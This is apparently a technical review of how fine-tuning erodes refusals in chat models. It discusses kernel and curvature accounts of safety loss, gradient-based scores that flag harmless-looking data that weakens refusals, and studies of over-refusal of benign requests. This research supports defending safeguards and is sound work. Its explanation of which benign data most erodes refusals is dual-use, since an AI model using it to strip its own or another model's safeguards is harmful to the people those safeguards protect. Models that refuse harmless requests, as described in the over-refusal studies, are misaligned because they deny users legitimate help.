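Low forgetting can mean that a network learned little in the first place. When networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes together, more feature learning always reduced test error. When they trained on the tasks in sequence, the laziest networks forgot least but made many errors even on the task they had just learned. Raising γ₀ towards 0.1 quickly reduced these errors with little extra forgetting, while raising it further brought smaller gains and much more forgetting. Average accuracy over all five tasks at the end of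 training was therefore highest at γ₀ ≈ 0.1. This optimum was the same at every width, so one could find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

The relative forgetting rate doesn't fully correct for poor learning. With two classes per task, guessing gives 50% accuracy. A network that reached 90% and fell to guessing would have a forgetting rate of 44%, but one that reached only 60% would have a rate of 17%. This effect probably doesn't explain the sharp rise in forgetting above γ₀ ≈ 0.1, since accuracy on newly learned tasks was improving only slowly there.

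The best γ₀ also depends on how similar the tasks are. Graldi and colleagues varied the fraction of pixels that stayed in place between tasks in Permuted MNIST. With more similar tasks, features changed less at the same γ₀, the transition came later, and the best γ₀ moved towards 1. Features learned on one task need little change if the next task uses the same ones.

Graldi and colleagues found a further effect on TinyImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. With five tasks of two classes each, the results resembled those on Split-CIFAR10. But with 40 classes per task, forgetting first rose with γ₀ and then fell, the best γ₀ was close to 1, and wider networks forgot less. After the first task, raising γ₀ further no longer made features change more. They call this a pretraining effect, because the first task seems to produce features that later tasks can reuse, so strong feature learning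 early on can make later training lazier.

### What the experiments establish

Graldi and colleagues set γ₀ directly while keeping the architecture and data the same, so their results are good evidence that raising it caused more forgetting in these networks. The evidence that feature change caused the extra forgetting is weaker, because γ₀ also affects other things. The learning rate rises with γ₀², and they suspect it becomes larger than optimal at high γ₀, which might trigger the sharp transition. The curvature of the loss also changed at around the same γ₀ as the transition and was correlated with forgetting.

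The results may not apply to language models, because these networks, like Chizat and colleagues' image classifiers, started from random weights. Graldi and colleagues also used one value of γ₀ for the whole sequence, so they didn't test a network that learns features freely at first and is lazy afterwards. A customer fine-tuning a chat model can control only the second stage. The TinyImageNet results suggest that the difference matters, although the 40-class tasks differed from the two-class tasks in amount of data as well as similarity.

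### Learning rates in language models

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models with about 1 billion weights each on Anthropic-HH, a set of assistant conversations, at several learning rates. Among versions with the same training loss, those trained at higher rates scored worse on six tests of general ability. The principal angles between their activations and those of the original models were also larger, so their features had changed more.

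The effects of individual steps suggest why. Doubling the length of a step roughly doubled the change in features but less than doubled the reduction in loss. Large steps therefore change the features more for each unit of loss they remove. Most of this difference appeared early in training.

Rofin and colleagues interpret low learning rates as lazy training, but they measured activations rather than the NTK and didn't compare the models with their linearised versions. They matched the models on training loss, not on performance in new conversations. Still, their comparison avoids the main problem with lazy networks, which is that they may forget less simply because they have learned less. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 6 million weights that learned English and then Spanish. Lower learning rates during fine-tuning led to less forgetting at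 the same Spanish loss, but took more steps.

Larger pretrained models may also forget less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports 7.5 points of forgetting on safety and truthfulness questions after a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on a small dataset, compared with 5.3 for a 14-billion model and 4.5 for a 32-billion one. This fits the pretraining effect, but larger models also start with higher scores, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

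### Behaviour can disappear before features change

Models can forget without their features changing. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The share of the other rules in the models' output soon fell from one half to nearly zero. But the models could still interpret those rules when they appeared in the context, and the internal representations of the rules changed only after orders of magnitude more steps.

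The two kinds of forgetting also responded differently to the learning rate. When it was cut tenfold, the behaviour took about ten times as many steps to disappear, while the representations took about a hundred times as many. Luo and colleagues attribute the slower change in the representations to accumulated noise in the updates. A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights could preserve the representations, but it didn't stop the model from losing the behaviour.

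Luo and colleagues found a similar sequence in a transformer trained on English and French and then only on English. The model stopped generating French well before 100 steps, while its representations of French deteriorated only later. If they reintroduced French before the representations deteriorated, the model recovered it immediately.

This resembles Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned chat models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after their refusals weaken. But the cause may differ, because training only on English directly lowers the probability of French, whereas harmless instructions contain no examples of complying with harmful requests.

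Stable representations also don't guarantee that training is lazy. For the lowest-level grammar rules, Luo and colleagues' linearised model suppressed the behaviour at the same speed as the real one, but its later training diverged.

### Starting from a fitted output layer

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a pretrained network with a new, randomly initialised output layer can distort its features. To limit this change, they proposed linear probing then fine-tuning, which first trains only the output layer and then all the weights.

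Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, used the kernel to explain why this helps. If V is the weight matrix of the output layer and h(x) the features entering it, the output is V h(x) plus a constant vector, and its kernel has two parts:

K(x, x′) = (h(x) · h(x′) + 1) I + V K_h(x, x′) Vᵀ

K_h is the kernel of the features, and I is the identity matrix. The first part comes from training the output layer and the second from training the features. One gradient step on x′ with residual r changes the features of x by

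change in h(x) ≈ η K_h(x, x′) Vᵀ r

Probing reduces this change by making the predictions more accurate, which shrinks r, and by making V larger. Because V appears twice in the second part of the kernel but only once in the feature change, doubling V halves the feature change needed for a given change in output through the features.

Tomihari and Sato tested RoBERTa-base on 13 classification datasets. On the entailment task RTE, probing increased the size of V from 0.78 to 31. The features then moved by 4.6 during LoRA training, compared with 10.6 without probing. In a separate test on film reviews, they rescaled V at the start of fine-tuning, and larger values almost always led to smaller feature changes. The rescaling test supports the explanation better than only comparing training with and without probing, because probing also improves the predictions.

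The benefit for chat models is probably smaller, because their fine-tuning normally keeps the existing output layer. Tomihari and Sato derived their equations for a single pass in the lazy regime and studied performance on the new task rather than the loss of old abilities.

### Reinforcement learning and the role of the data

Reinforcement fine-tuning often preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. One possible reason is that its training is lazier, since Nguyen and colleagues found that a linearised model often approximates the result of reinforcement learning well. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, instead attribute most of the difference to the training data.

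They taught two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images and text, to reassemble pictures cut into nine pieces, which neither could do beforehand. The supervised runs used answers alone, answers with reasoning written by GPT-4o, or correct solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows percentage accuracy on the puzzles and on RefCOCO, an older task of locating a described object in a picture.

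| Training | 3B: puzzles | 3B: RefCOCO | 7B: puzzles | 7B: RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.8 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66 | 88.4 | 75 | 89.4 |
| Supervised, answers only | 53 | 6.1 | 80 | 32.9 |
| Supervised, GPT-4o reasoning | 70 | 74.2 | 78 | 52.5 |
| Supervised, reinforcement-trained model's solutions | 70 | 84.6 | 81 | 81.4 |

Training on the reinforcement-trained model's solutions instead of GPT-4o's reasoning closed about three quarters of the gap on RefCOCO between supervised and reinforcement learning. The supervised runs used the same learning rate and batch size, so this is strong evidence that the data matter. Some of the damage from training on bare answers may be a change of format, because the model often answered RefCOCO questions with a list of numbers, as in the puzzles.

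Differences other than the data may explain the remaining quarter. Supervised training used ten times the learning rate of reinforcement learning, which also included a penalty for moving away from a reference model's predictions. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the supervised learning rate, the smaller model's RefCOCO score was 0.2% after 300 steps on GPT-4o's reasoning, compared with 80.5% after training on the reinforcement-trained model's solutions. The effect of the data therefore depends heavily on the learning rate.

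The training data seem to explain more of the difference in text-only models. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on mathematics problems with GPT-4o's reasoning, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 80.6% to 64.4%. When it trained instead on solutions from a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, the score fell only to 80.0%, close to the 80.5% after reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that models forget less with reinforcement learning mainly because they train on their own output, rather than because of a penalty on changing their predictions.

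To explain these results, Zhang and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the size of the kernel between new and old examples. The bound was much larger for bare answers than for answers with reasoning. But for the smaller image model, it was generally smaller for GPT-4o's reasoning than for the reinforcement-trained model's solutions, even though GPT-4o's reasoning caused more forgetting. The kernel's size therefore can't explain that difference.

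They point out that the original model already assigned higher probability to the reinforcement-trained model's solutions than to GPT-4o's reasoning. Under plain gradient descent, the kernel is symmetric, so if learning the old material made these solutions more likely, learning the solutions should also make the old material more likely. This argument assumes that the kernel has stayed similar since pretraining and that the old material is what made the solutions likely. A simpler possibility is that likely text leaves smaller residuals and so causes smaller updates. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of kernel size would not detect this effect because it divides out the size of the residuals.

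Neither explanation requires feature learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that even a linear classifier can forget when every new label is correct, because fitting the style of the new answers can shift the boundary between their meanings.

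## Loss of refusal as a kernel prediction

A chat model usually stops refusing a harmful request once fine-tuning pushes its refusal margin for that request below zero. To first order, the change in the margin is a sum of one term per training example, and anyone with the original model can compute these terms before fine-tuning begins. Researchers have used closely related scores to screen harmless-looking data for examples that weaken refusals, with good results in some experiments and poor results in others.

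### The margin as a sum over training examples

For a harmful request x, the refusal margin is

m(x) = log p(refuse | x) − log p(comply | x)

Both probabilities refer to how the reply starts. At a margin of 3, a refusal is about 20 times as likely as compliance.

Suppose a customer's data pair each request xᵢ with an answer yᵢ. Fine-tuning increases log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), so one step of plain gradient descent on a batch of examples moves the weights by

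Δw = η Σ ∇log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A first-order expansion of the margin then gives

change in m(x) ≈ η Σ ∇m(x) · ∇log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

An example lowers the margin if its inner product is negative. In that case, the weight change that makes the example's answer more likely also makes refusing x less likely relative to complying.

The change over a whole run is the sum of these changes at each step. In the lazy regime, the tangent features from the start of training can be used at every step, and only the residuals need updating. Predicting the change from a single step doesn't require a kernel matrix. The margin and the log-probability of an answer are both single numbers, so each has one gradient, and the prediction is the inner product of the two gradients.

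### Three factors in the change

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one example on another into three factors. With the residual as target minus prediction, their formula for a single next token is

change in log p(x) ≈ η A(x) K(x, x′) r(x′)

Here log p(x) is the list of log-probabilities the model assigns to each token in its vocabulary after the input x, and x′ is the training input.

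The residual r(x′) is the push from the training example x′ towards the correct token and away from the others. The empirical NTK, K(x, x′), converts that push into changes in the token scores on x.

The softmax sensitivity A(x) then converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities, from each score's change. If every score rises by the same amount, no probability changes. If only one token's score rises, by 0.01, its log-probability rises by 0.0095 if the token had a probability of 5%, but by only 0.001 if it had a probability of 90%.

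This last factor cancels out of a margin between two single tokens because the softmax subtracts the same average from both. The margin is therefore the difference between their scores, and its change depends only on the kernel and the residual.

The softmax can still make a steady fall in the margin look like a sudden loss of refusals. If refusing and complying were the only options, a margin of 6 would give a 99.8% chance of refusal. Lowering the margin to 3 would leave the chance at 95%, but lowering it by another 3, to 0, would cut the chance to 50%.

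Ren and Sutherland used their framework to suggest why fine-tuning can increase some kinds of hallucination, such as answering one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another. On the kernel account, safety erosion has much the same cause, because the model opens its reply to a harmful request the way it learned to open replies to harmless ones.

### From one token to a whole reply

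An answer contains many tokens, and the model predicts each of them from the request and all the tokens before it. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, handles this by treating each position as a separate prediction. During fine-tuning, the model reads the given answer instead of its own output and can't see later tokens, so every position has its own residual. The change at position j of a reply is then a sum over the positions l of the training answer:

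change in log p at position j ≈ η Σ Aⱼ Kⱼₗ rₗ

This makes the full kernel enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the block for a single pair of positions has 10 billion entries. Researchers therefore reduce each answer to one gradient or study only the first token.

The margin is also more complicated for whole replies. After the first token, a refusal and a compliant reply give the model different text to continue, so the softmax factors no longer cancel. A refusal can begin in many ways, so the margin has to combine the probabilities of many openings.

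Finally, the formula describes the probability the model assigns to a fixed reply, but in use the model generates its own reply, and one changed token alters the context for every token after it. A margin based only on the openings of replies largely avoids this problem, but it misses replies that start with an apology and then comply.

### Why harmless examples can lower the margin

A harmless example lowers the refusal margin if its tangent features overlap in the right way with those of the harmful request and its residual pushes the model toward a direct answer. The residual nearly always does this, because training responses to ordinary requests start by answering them.

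A harmful and a harmless request can also easily overlap in the kernel, even if the model clearly distinguishes them. In Tomihari and Sato's formula, the output layer's part of the kernel depends on the inner product of the hidden states. If the harmful request has the hidden state (3, 1) and the harmless one has (3, −1), a probe can separate them perfectly by the sign of the second number, but their inner product is still 8.

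Suppose we now train only the output layer, without a bias term, on an answer to the harmless request that opens with "Here". If the model gave this opening a probability of 30% and refusals almost none, the residual is 0.7 for "Here" and about zero for a refusal. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an inner product of 8 between the two requests' hidden states, one step raises the score of "Here" on the harmful request by 0.01 × 8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The margin between refusing and "Here" falls by the same amount. A margin of 2.8 would reach zero after 50 such steps if the residual for "Here" stayed at 0.7. If the harmful request's hidden state had been (1, 3), the inner product would have been zero and the margin would not have changed.

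The example could explain why Cao and colleagues' probe still separated harmful requests from harmless ones after refusals had weakened. A probe needs only some difference between two groups to separate them, but training on one group will affect the other unless their tangent features are nearly perpendicular.

It also shows why the choice of openings matters. If the training answer had begun with "The", the score of "Here" would have fallen, and the margin between refusing and "Here" would have risen slightly. A margin that counted both openings as compliance would still have fallen, provided "The" was not much less likely than "Here" on the harmful request. Narrow tasks may weaken refusals less partly because their answers open in ways that would make little sense as replies to harmful requests. This is one possible reason school mathematics problems weakened refusals less than Alpaca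 did in most of Cao and colleagues' runs.

Safety training includes refusals, which raise the margin. A customer's dataset usually has none, so nothing in it counteracts the margin's fall. *DataShield*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, bases a data filter on the similar observation that harmless fine-tuning makes models more compliant overall.

### When the lazy assumption is plausible

Lazy training is more plausible if the model already gives the training answers high probability, because small residuals move the weights less, as in Malladi and colleagues' theorem about natural tasks. But they also cause less drift. In the example above, if the model had already opened with "Here" 99% of the time, each step would have lowered the margin by only 0.0008, and reaching zero would have taken 3,500 steps. The kernel account is therefore most likely to hold where it tends to predict the least damage.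 It can still predict a serious loss of refusals from small residuals if many examples push in the same direction, or if the harmful requests have much longer tangent features than the training examples.

Ren relies on the weaker assumption that the ranking of influences stays fairly stable even if the kernel changes. In a network learning to classify handwritten digits, the size of the kernel changed a lot during training, but the ranking of digits by the strength of their kernel with one another mostly stayed the same. If the same were true of chat models, the starting kernel could be used to rank datasets by the damage they do, but not to predict how far a margin would fall. However, Ren measured only the kernel's size, and predicting whether a margin rises or falls also requires the kernel's signs.

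Those signs may not be stable. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the influence of one example on another can change sign as a network moves between stages of learning, and confirms such changes in a toy model. They would matter less for a short fine-tuning run, which may stay within a single stage.

### Four testable predictions

The kernel account makes four predictions about refusals:

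- Gradients taken before training can rank datasets by how much they will weaken refusals.
- The effects of separate groups of examples on the margin add up.
- The order of the examples within a run matters little.
- A linearised model loses its refusals on the same requests, and by about the same amount, as the real one.

The effects of separate groups of examples add up exactly only while the residuals hardly change. If the model learns nearly the same thing from two groups, training on both will lower the margin by little more than training on one. The linearised model predicts how far the combined effect falls short of the sum, so a fair test would compare that prediction with the real shortfall.

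To see why order should matter little, take a model with a single output and squared error. Swapping two neighbouring steps, on examples i and j, changes the output on x by

η² K(xᵢ, xⱼ) × (K(x, xᵢ) rⱼ − K(x, xⱼ) rᵢ)

The effect of swapping two steps scales with the square of the learning rate, whereas the effect of each step scales with the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, kernels of 3 and residuals of 1 and 0.5, the swap changes the output by 0.00045, which is 1% of the total change. Order can matter much more if a run trains on all of one dataset before another, as with the successive tasks that Doan and colleagues studied.

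### Ranking examples by their starting gradients

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, were early to use gradients to find harmless examples that weaken refusals. They compared the gradient of each candidate example with the average gradients of harmful and safe answers to the same harmful requests. The difference between these two averages is the gradient of an average refusal margin. Their score is therefore the first-order fall in the margin that training on the example would cause, divided by the learning rate, except that they first scale the gradients to a standard length.

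They tested the score by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and having GPT-3.5 grade its replies to 520 harmful instructions. The table shows the average percentage of replies that received the worst grade, which was zero for the original model.

| Source of examples | Highest-risk 100 | Random 100 | Lowest-risk 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 66.5 | 13.0 | 3.8 |
| Dolly | 53.3 | 8.2 | 17.5 |
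| GSM8K | 53.4 | 41.0 | 19.4 |

The score separated the highest-risk examples from the lowest-risk ones in all three datasets, which is good evidence that the starting gradients contain some information about later damage. The score was worse at identifying safe data. The lowest-risk Dolly examples did more damage on average than random ones, although results varied enough between runs that this could be chance. The lowest-risk mathematics examples may also have taught the model less, since they raised its GSM8K accuracy from 18.4% to 19.2%, while random examples raised it to 21.0%.

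Random mathematics problems did more damage here than random Alpaca examples, the reverse of what Cao and colleagues usually found. The two studies used different models and training settings. A general rule about types of data can't explain such a reversal, but a kernel calculation might, because it starts from a particular model. In this case the gradients were at least consistent with the result, since their average cosine with the gradients of harmful answers was higher for GSM8K (0.01) than for random selections (about −0.04).

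A score based only on similarity to harmful answers failed to identify the most damaging examples. On Dolly, fine-tuning on the 100 examples it ranked highest led to 4.9% harmful replies, compared with 47.9% for the 100 it ranked lowest. On Alpaca, the figures were 46.6% and 53.1%. He and colleagues found this surprising and suspected that other factors, which the similarity doesn't capture, were involved. One may be the effect on refusals, which also changes the margin. An example can make harmful answers slightly less likely and still shift the margin towards them if it makes refusals less likely by even more. This could also be why random examples did some damage despite their negative cosine.

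Hidden states alone were less reliable than gradients. Ranking examples by how closely their final hidden states matched those of harmful answers worked on Alpaca, but on GSM8K the highest-ranked examples led to 18.3% harmful replies and the lowest-ranked to 47.3%. One might expect this if the backward signals matter, since the kernel contains them as well as the hidden states. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the hidden-state score used only harmful answers, while the gradient score also used safe ones.

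The results of repeated runs are harder to reconcile with the prediction about order. Fine-tuning on the same 100 high-risk Dolly examples with five random seeds gave harmful-reply rates with a standard deviation of 17.4 percentage points. He and colleagues trained all the weights rather than adding randomly initialised LoRA matrices, so the seeds presumably changed little besides the order of the examples. If many margins ended up close to zero, small differences between runs could have tipped many replies from refusal to compliance. If not, order mattered more than the first-order account allows. Measuring the margins would show which explanation is right.

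He and colleagues also found that smaller batches led to more harmful replies, which the kernel account can explain fairly easily. With a fixed number of passes over the data and a loss averaged over each batch, halving the batch size doubles the number of steps and roughly doubles the early drift.

### Scoring examples by cumulative drift

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tested screening methods on newer models and whole datasets. They first tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat during LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. For comparison, they defined a danger direction, which is the total weight change from training on unsafe answers, and a safety direction, which is the total change from further safety training.

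In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction as safety declined, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero or became slightly negative. Harmless fine-tuning therefore moves the weights partly along the direction they follow when a model trains on unsafe answers, and doesn't seem to reverse the changes that further safety training would make.

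Wang and colleagues then gave each example a risk score, which measures how much more the update from training on it points along the danger direction than along the safety direction. If training is lazy, the total weight change from unsafe data is a weighted sum of the unsafe examples' tangent features. Projecting a new example's update onto this change amounts to adding up kernel entries between the new example and the unsafe ones, so the score is closely related to the one He and colleagues used.

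To test the score, they divided each dataset into fifths by risk, fine-tuned a separate model on each fifth and measured the percentage of harmful replies. They compared the score with several baselines, including a version of He and colleagues' gradient score and a reward model that judges the text of each example without gradients. Each cell in the table gives two percentages of harmful replies, the first for the model trained on the highest-risk fifth and the second for the model trained on the lowest-risk fifth.

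| Model and data | Drift score | Gradient score | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71, 3 | 3, 16 | 60, 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 51, 3 | 2, 6 | 51, 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 80, 5 | 57, 17 | 68, 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 66, 0 | 33, 27 | 70, 16 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45, 0 | 22, 12 | 44, 0 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 30, 0 | 5, 6 | 19, 0 |

The drift score in the table uses the more successful of two danger directions. Across both directions, harmful replies fell steadily from the highest-risk fifth to the lowest in 10 of 12 tests. The gradient score and the reward model each showed this pattern in one of six tests, and the other baselines in none.

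The gradient score's poor results count against the prediction that starting gradients rank data by damage. In three of the six tests, the fifth of the data it ranked most dangerous did less damage than the fifth it ranked safest. But Wang and colleagues subtracted the similarity to two sets of safe answers, which gives refusals more weight than the margin does. Their result is therefore somewhat stronger evidence against their version of the score than against the margin calculation itself.

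The drift score's success also doesn't clearly support a fixed kernel, because Wang and colleagues didn't compute its danger part at the starting weights. They used checkpoints from about 65% to 98% of the way through earlier fine-tuning runs, choosing ones where safety was especially sensitive to movement along the danger direction. In three of the 12 tests, they passed over the most sensitive checkpoints. They say they did this when the top-ranked checkpoint's scores didn't consistently predict the damage. The results therefore probably overstate how well the method would do on new data.

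For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, switching to a less sensitive checkpoint cut the gap between the highest-risk and lowest-risk fifths from 69 percentage points to 37. With a fixed kernel and a single output, only an example's residual would change during training, so its gradient would keep the same direction, up to its sign. The result doesn't rule out a fixed kernel, because a language model has many outputs and its residuals can change direction, but a simple fixed-kernel account gives little reason to expect so large an effect.

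Scaling the updates to a standard length mattered even more. Without it, the gap shrank to 13 points, and the score favoured examples with very short answers, which have large starting gradients. Under the kernel account, raw gradients should give the right ranking for a single small step. The prediction is different after ten passes over the data, as in these experiments, because the model has had time to fit the examples with large gradients, and the drift formula for long training divides by each example's kernel with itself. Raw gradients may therefore have failed because of the length of the run, and their failure doesn't by itself show that the kernel changed.

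The reward model's average gap between the highest-risk and lowest-risk fifths was 44 points, not far below the drift score's 50. Much of the difference between these fifths may therefore come from features of the text that a classifier can detect without access to the model's gradients.

Wang and colleagues also found that scores computed on one model ranked the fifths correctly for another, including from Qwen to Llama and from a model with 8 billion weights to one with 32 billion. A customer could therefore screen data using scores computed on a small open model. The result also suggests that the ranking depends partly on features of the data that affect many models similarly. The kernel account is consistent with this only if the models' kernels rank the examples similarly.

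These results are still hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' finding that gradient conflict with safety didn't predict damage. Conflict, margin and drift scores differ in their details, and the differences seem to matter a great deal.

### The same kernel and excessive refusals

If training on direct answers can weaken refusals of harmful requests, training on refusals should make a model refuse some harmless ones. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Ren and Sutherland's formula to study this problem, called over-refusal, in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process because the request resembles a violent one.

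Three base models were fine-tuned on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As the models learned to refuse harmful requests, they also began to refuse harmless ones that sounded harmful, eventually more than 20% of them. During early and middle training, one model's probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes rose to about 10%.

To find the cause, Lu and colleagues measured the kernel for the first token of the reply, using 25 requests of each kind. The kernel between harmful and harmful-sounding requests was large and stayed roughly constant throughout safety training. This is some of the most direct evidence that a kernel relevant to refusals can stay stable during fine-tuning. However, they measured only its overall size, relative to the kernel of a request with itself. The individual entries, which determine whether a refusal becomes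 more or less likely, could have changed without affecting that size.

To reduce the overlap, Lu and colleagues add a stage before safety training. It trains the model to give harmful and merely harmful-sounding requests different activations at a middle layer, while the later layers stay frozen. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a weighted similarity between these activations sets an upper limit on the size of the kernel, so pushing the activations apart lowers that limit. They report that ordinary safety training then produced fewer unnecessary refusals while keeping its safety benefits.

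This experiment supports the kernel account more strongly than a correlation would, because it changes the overlap and then measures the spillover. But it doesn't isolate the kernel's effect, since the preliminary stage also gives the model clearer information about which requests are harmful, which could reduce over-refusal in other ways.

The kernel is symmetric under plain gradient descent, so an overlap that spreads refusals to harmless requests should also spread direct answers to harmful ones. This would help explain a trade-off Lu and colleagues describe in earlier work, in which methods that reduce over-refusal often make models worse at refusing harmful requests.

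### Comparing real and linearised refusals

None of these scoring or over-refusal experiments compared a fine-tuned model's refusals with those of its linearised version. Nguyen and colleagues compared real and linearised language models, but on reasoning problems. The works discussed here therefore do not test the kernel account's most direct prediction.

A first test could compare the actual change in each harmful request's margin after ordinary fine-tuning with the first-order change computed from the same fine-tuned weights. If the two agreed, a second test could train the linearised model from the start and check whether it lost the same refusals as the ordinary model, both on data that usually weaken refusal and on data that usually don't. Training on two groups of examples separately and then together would test whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

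Measuring margins would also help interpret a pattern Wang and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B. Early in fine-tuning on Dolly, the weights moved quickly along the danger direction, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later, the movement slowed and the score dropped below 1. A steadily falling margin could produce this pattern, because replies change most when the margin is close to zero. A change in the tangent features could also produce it, by making the model more sensitive to each further step. The linearised margins would follow the real ones throughout under the first explanation, but diverge from them as the collapse began under the second.

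## Curvature as an explanation of safety loss

A fine-tuning run can weaken refusals even if its first step barely changes them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues (2026) argue that the weights first move in a direction that hardly affects safety, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends their path into directions that do. On their account, the decline in safety grows as the fourth power of training time.

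They present this as a failure of static, first-order geometry. However, the path can bend in the same way in a linearised model, so curvature is an alternative to the kernel account only if the tangent features change too. The published proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap, and the experiments don't measure how safety declines over time.

### What a weight change costs

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal replies to safety-related prompts. They assume that the original chat model already gives every reply its ideal probability. The loss of safety is then the KL divergence between the original model's replies and the fine-tuned model's. This divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so it has no first-order term, and a small weight change Δ costs

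safety loss ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ, where F = E[s sᵀ] and s = ∇log p(y | x)

F is the Fisher matrix, averaged over safety prompts x and the original model's replies y. It plays the same role as K_eval in Awasthi and colleagues' theorem, but it measures changes in probabilities instead of raw outputs. If refusing and complying were the only options, each harmful request would contribute p(1 − p) ∇m ∇mᵀ to the average, where m is the refusal margin for that request and p is the probability of refusing it.

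*The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, provides some direct evidence for the quadratic formula. It compares the formula's predictions with the actual loss of alignment in LLaMA-3-8B over 30 tasks and reports an R² of 0.991. But the formula needs the weight change as an input, so it can't by itself predict how fine-tuning on a dataset will affect alignment.

Like Doan and colleagues' forgetting score, this measure has no sign. Because the original model counts as ideal, fine-tuning that made its refusals firmer would also register as a loss. The refusal margin distinguishes firmer refusals from weaker ones.

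### The Alignment Instability Condition

The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a weight change reduces safety the most. Springer and colleagues call the span of the top d eigenvectors the sensitive subspace. A random weight change would lie mostly outside it. If 100 directions out of 3 billion were sensitive, they would account for an average of one part in 30 million of the change's squared length.

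Fine-tuning does far more damage than that, so at least one assumption behind the random-update model must be wrong. Springer and colleagues mainly blame the assumption that the geometry stays fixed during training. But dropping the assumption that updates are random is enough to explain the extra damage. Harmless instructions and harmful requests can share tangent features, and when they do, the first gradient already overlaps with the sensitive subspace more than a random update would.

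Their theory concerns the case in which that overlap is very small. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, H the matrix of second derivatives of that loss (its Hessian), and P the projection onto the sensitive subspace. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The top d eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to at most ε.
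- **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient has almost no component in the sensitive subspace: ‖P g‖ ≤ ε.
- **Curvature coupling.** The bending of the path has a substantial component there: ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ.

This γ is unrelated to the tangent-space overlap that has the same symbol. The vector H g appears because it is the rate at which the direction of training changes. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights move at velocity −g. The gradient therefore changes at a rate of −H g, so the weights have acceleration H g.

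### Where the fourth power comes from

Expanding the path in time gives

w(t) − w₀ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

For plain gradient descent, t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Projecting onto the sensitive subspace and weighting by F^½ gives a lower bound on the drift that matters for safety:

‖F^½ P (w(t) − w₀)‖ ≥ γt²/2 − at − Ct³, where a = ‖F^½ P g‖

If the first-order term a is zero, the drift grows as t². The safety loss is half the square of the drift, so to leading order it is at least

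½ × (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling a short training time would therefore multiply the loss by 16. With ordinary first-order overlap, the drift grows in proportion to t and the loss grows as t², so doubling the time multiplies the loss by only 4. Batra and colleagues derive a quadratic law like this for a model that goes through a series of adaptations. The two laws are compatible because they describe different amounts of initial overlap.

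The corollary in the main text of Springer and colleagues' paper has an extra factor of λ. It gives the loss as proportional to λγ²t⁴, but γ already includes F^½ and therefore the eigenvalues of F. The proof in the appendix correctly ends with γ²t⁴. Doubling every entry of F should double the loss, and it doubles γ² but quadruples λγ². The λ would be correct if γ measured only ‖P H g‖, without the F^½ weighting.

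The fourth-power law in the corollary is also supposed to hold for all sufficiently short times, including those arbitrarily close to zero, which requires a to be exactly zero. If a is nonzero, the linear term dominates at first, and the quadratic term overtakes it only at t = 2a/γ. With a = 0.01 and γ = 0.2, for example, this happens at t = 0.1. The law also needs the cubic term to still be small at that point, so it applies only within a window of training times, and no such window exists if a is too large.

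The value of a also need not be small when g is nearly orthogonal to the sensitive subspace. The bound on a is ε times the square root of the largest eigenvalue of F, which the theory assumes is large. Suppose a refusal margin has a gradient of length 100, the fine-tuning gradient has length 10, and the cosine between them is 0.01. Their inner product is 10, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the margin changes by 0.1 per step. Thirty such steps could lower the margin by 3 even without curvature.

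### A gap in the proof

The quadratic formula for the safety loss has an error of order ‖Δ‖³. Since the weights move a distance proportional to t, this error can be of order t³. For short times, that is larger than the t⁴ that the corollary is meant to establish.

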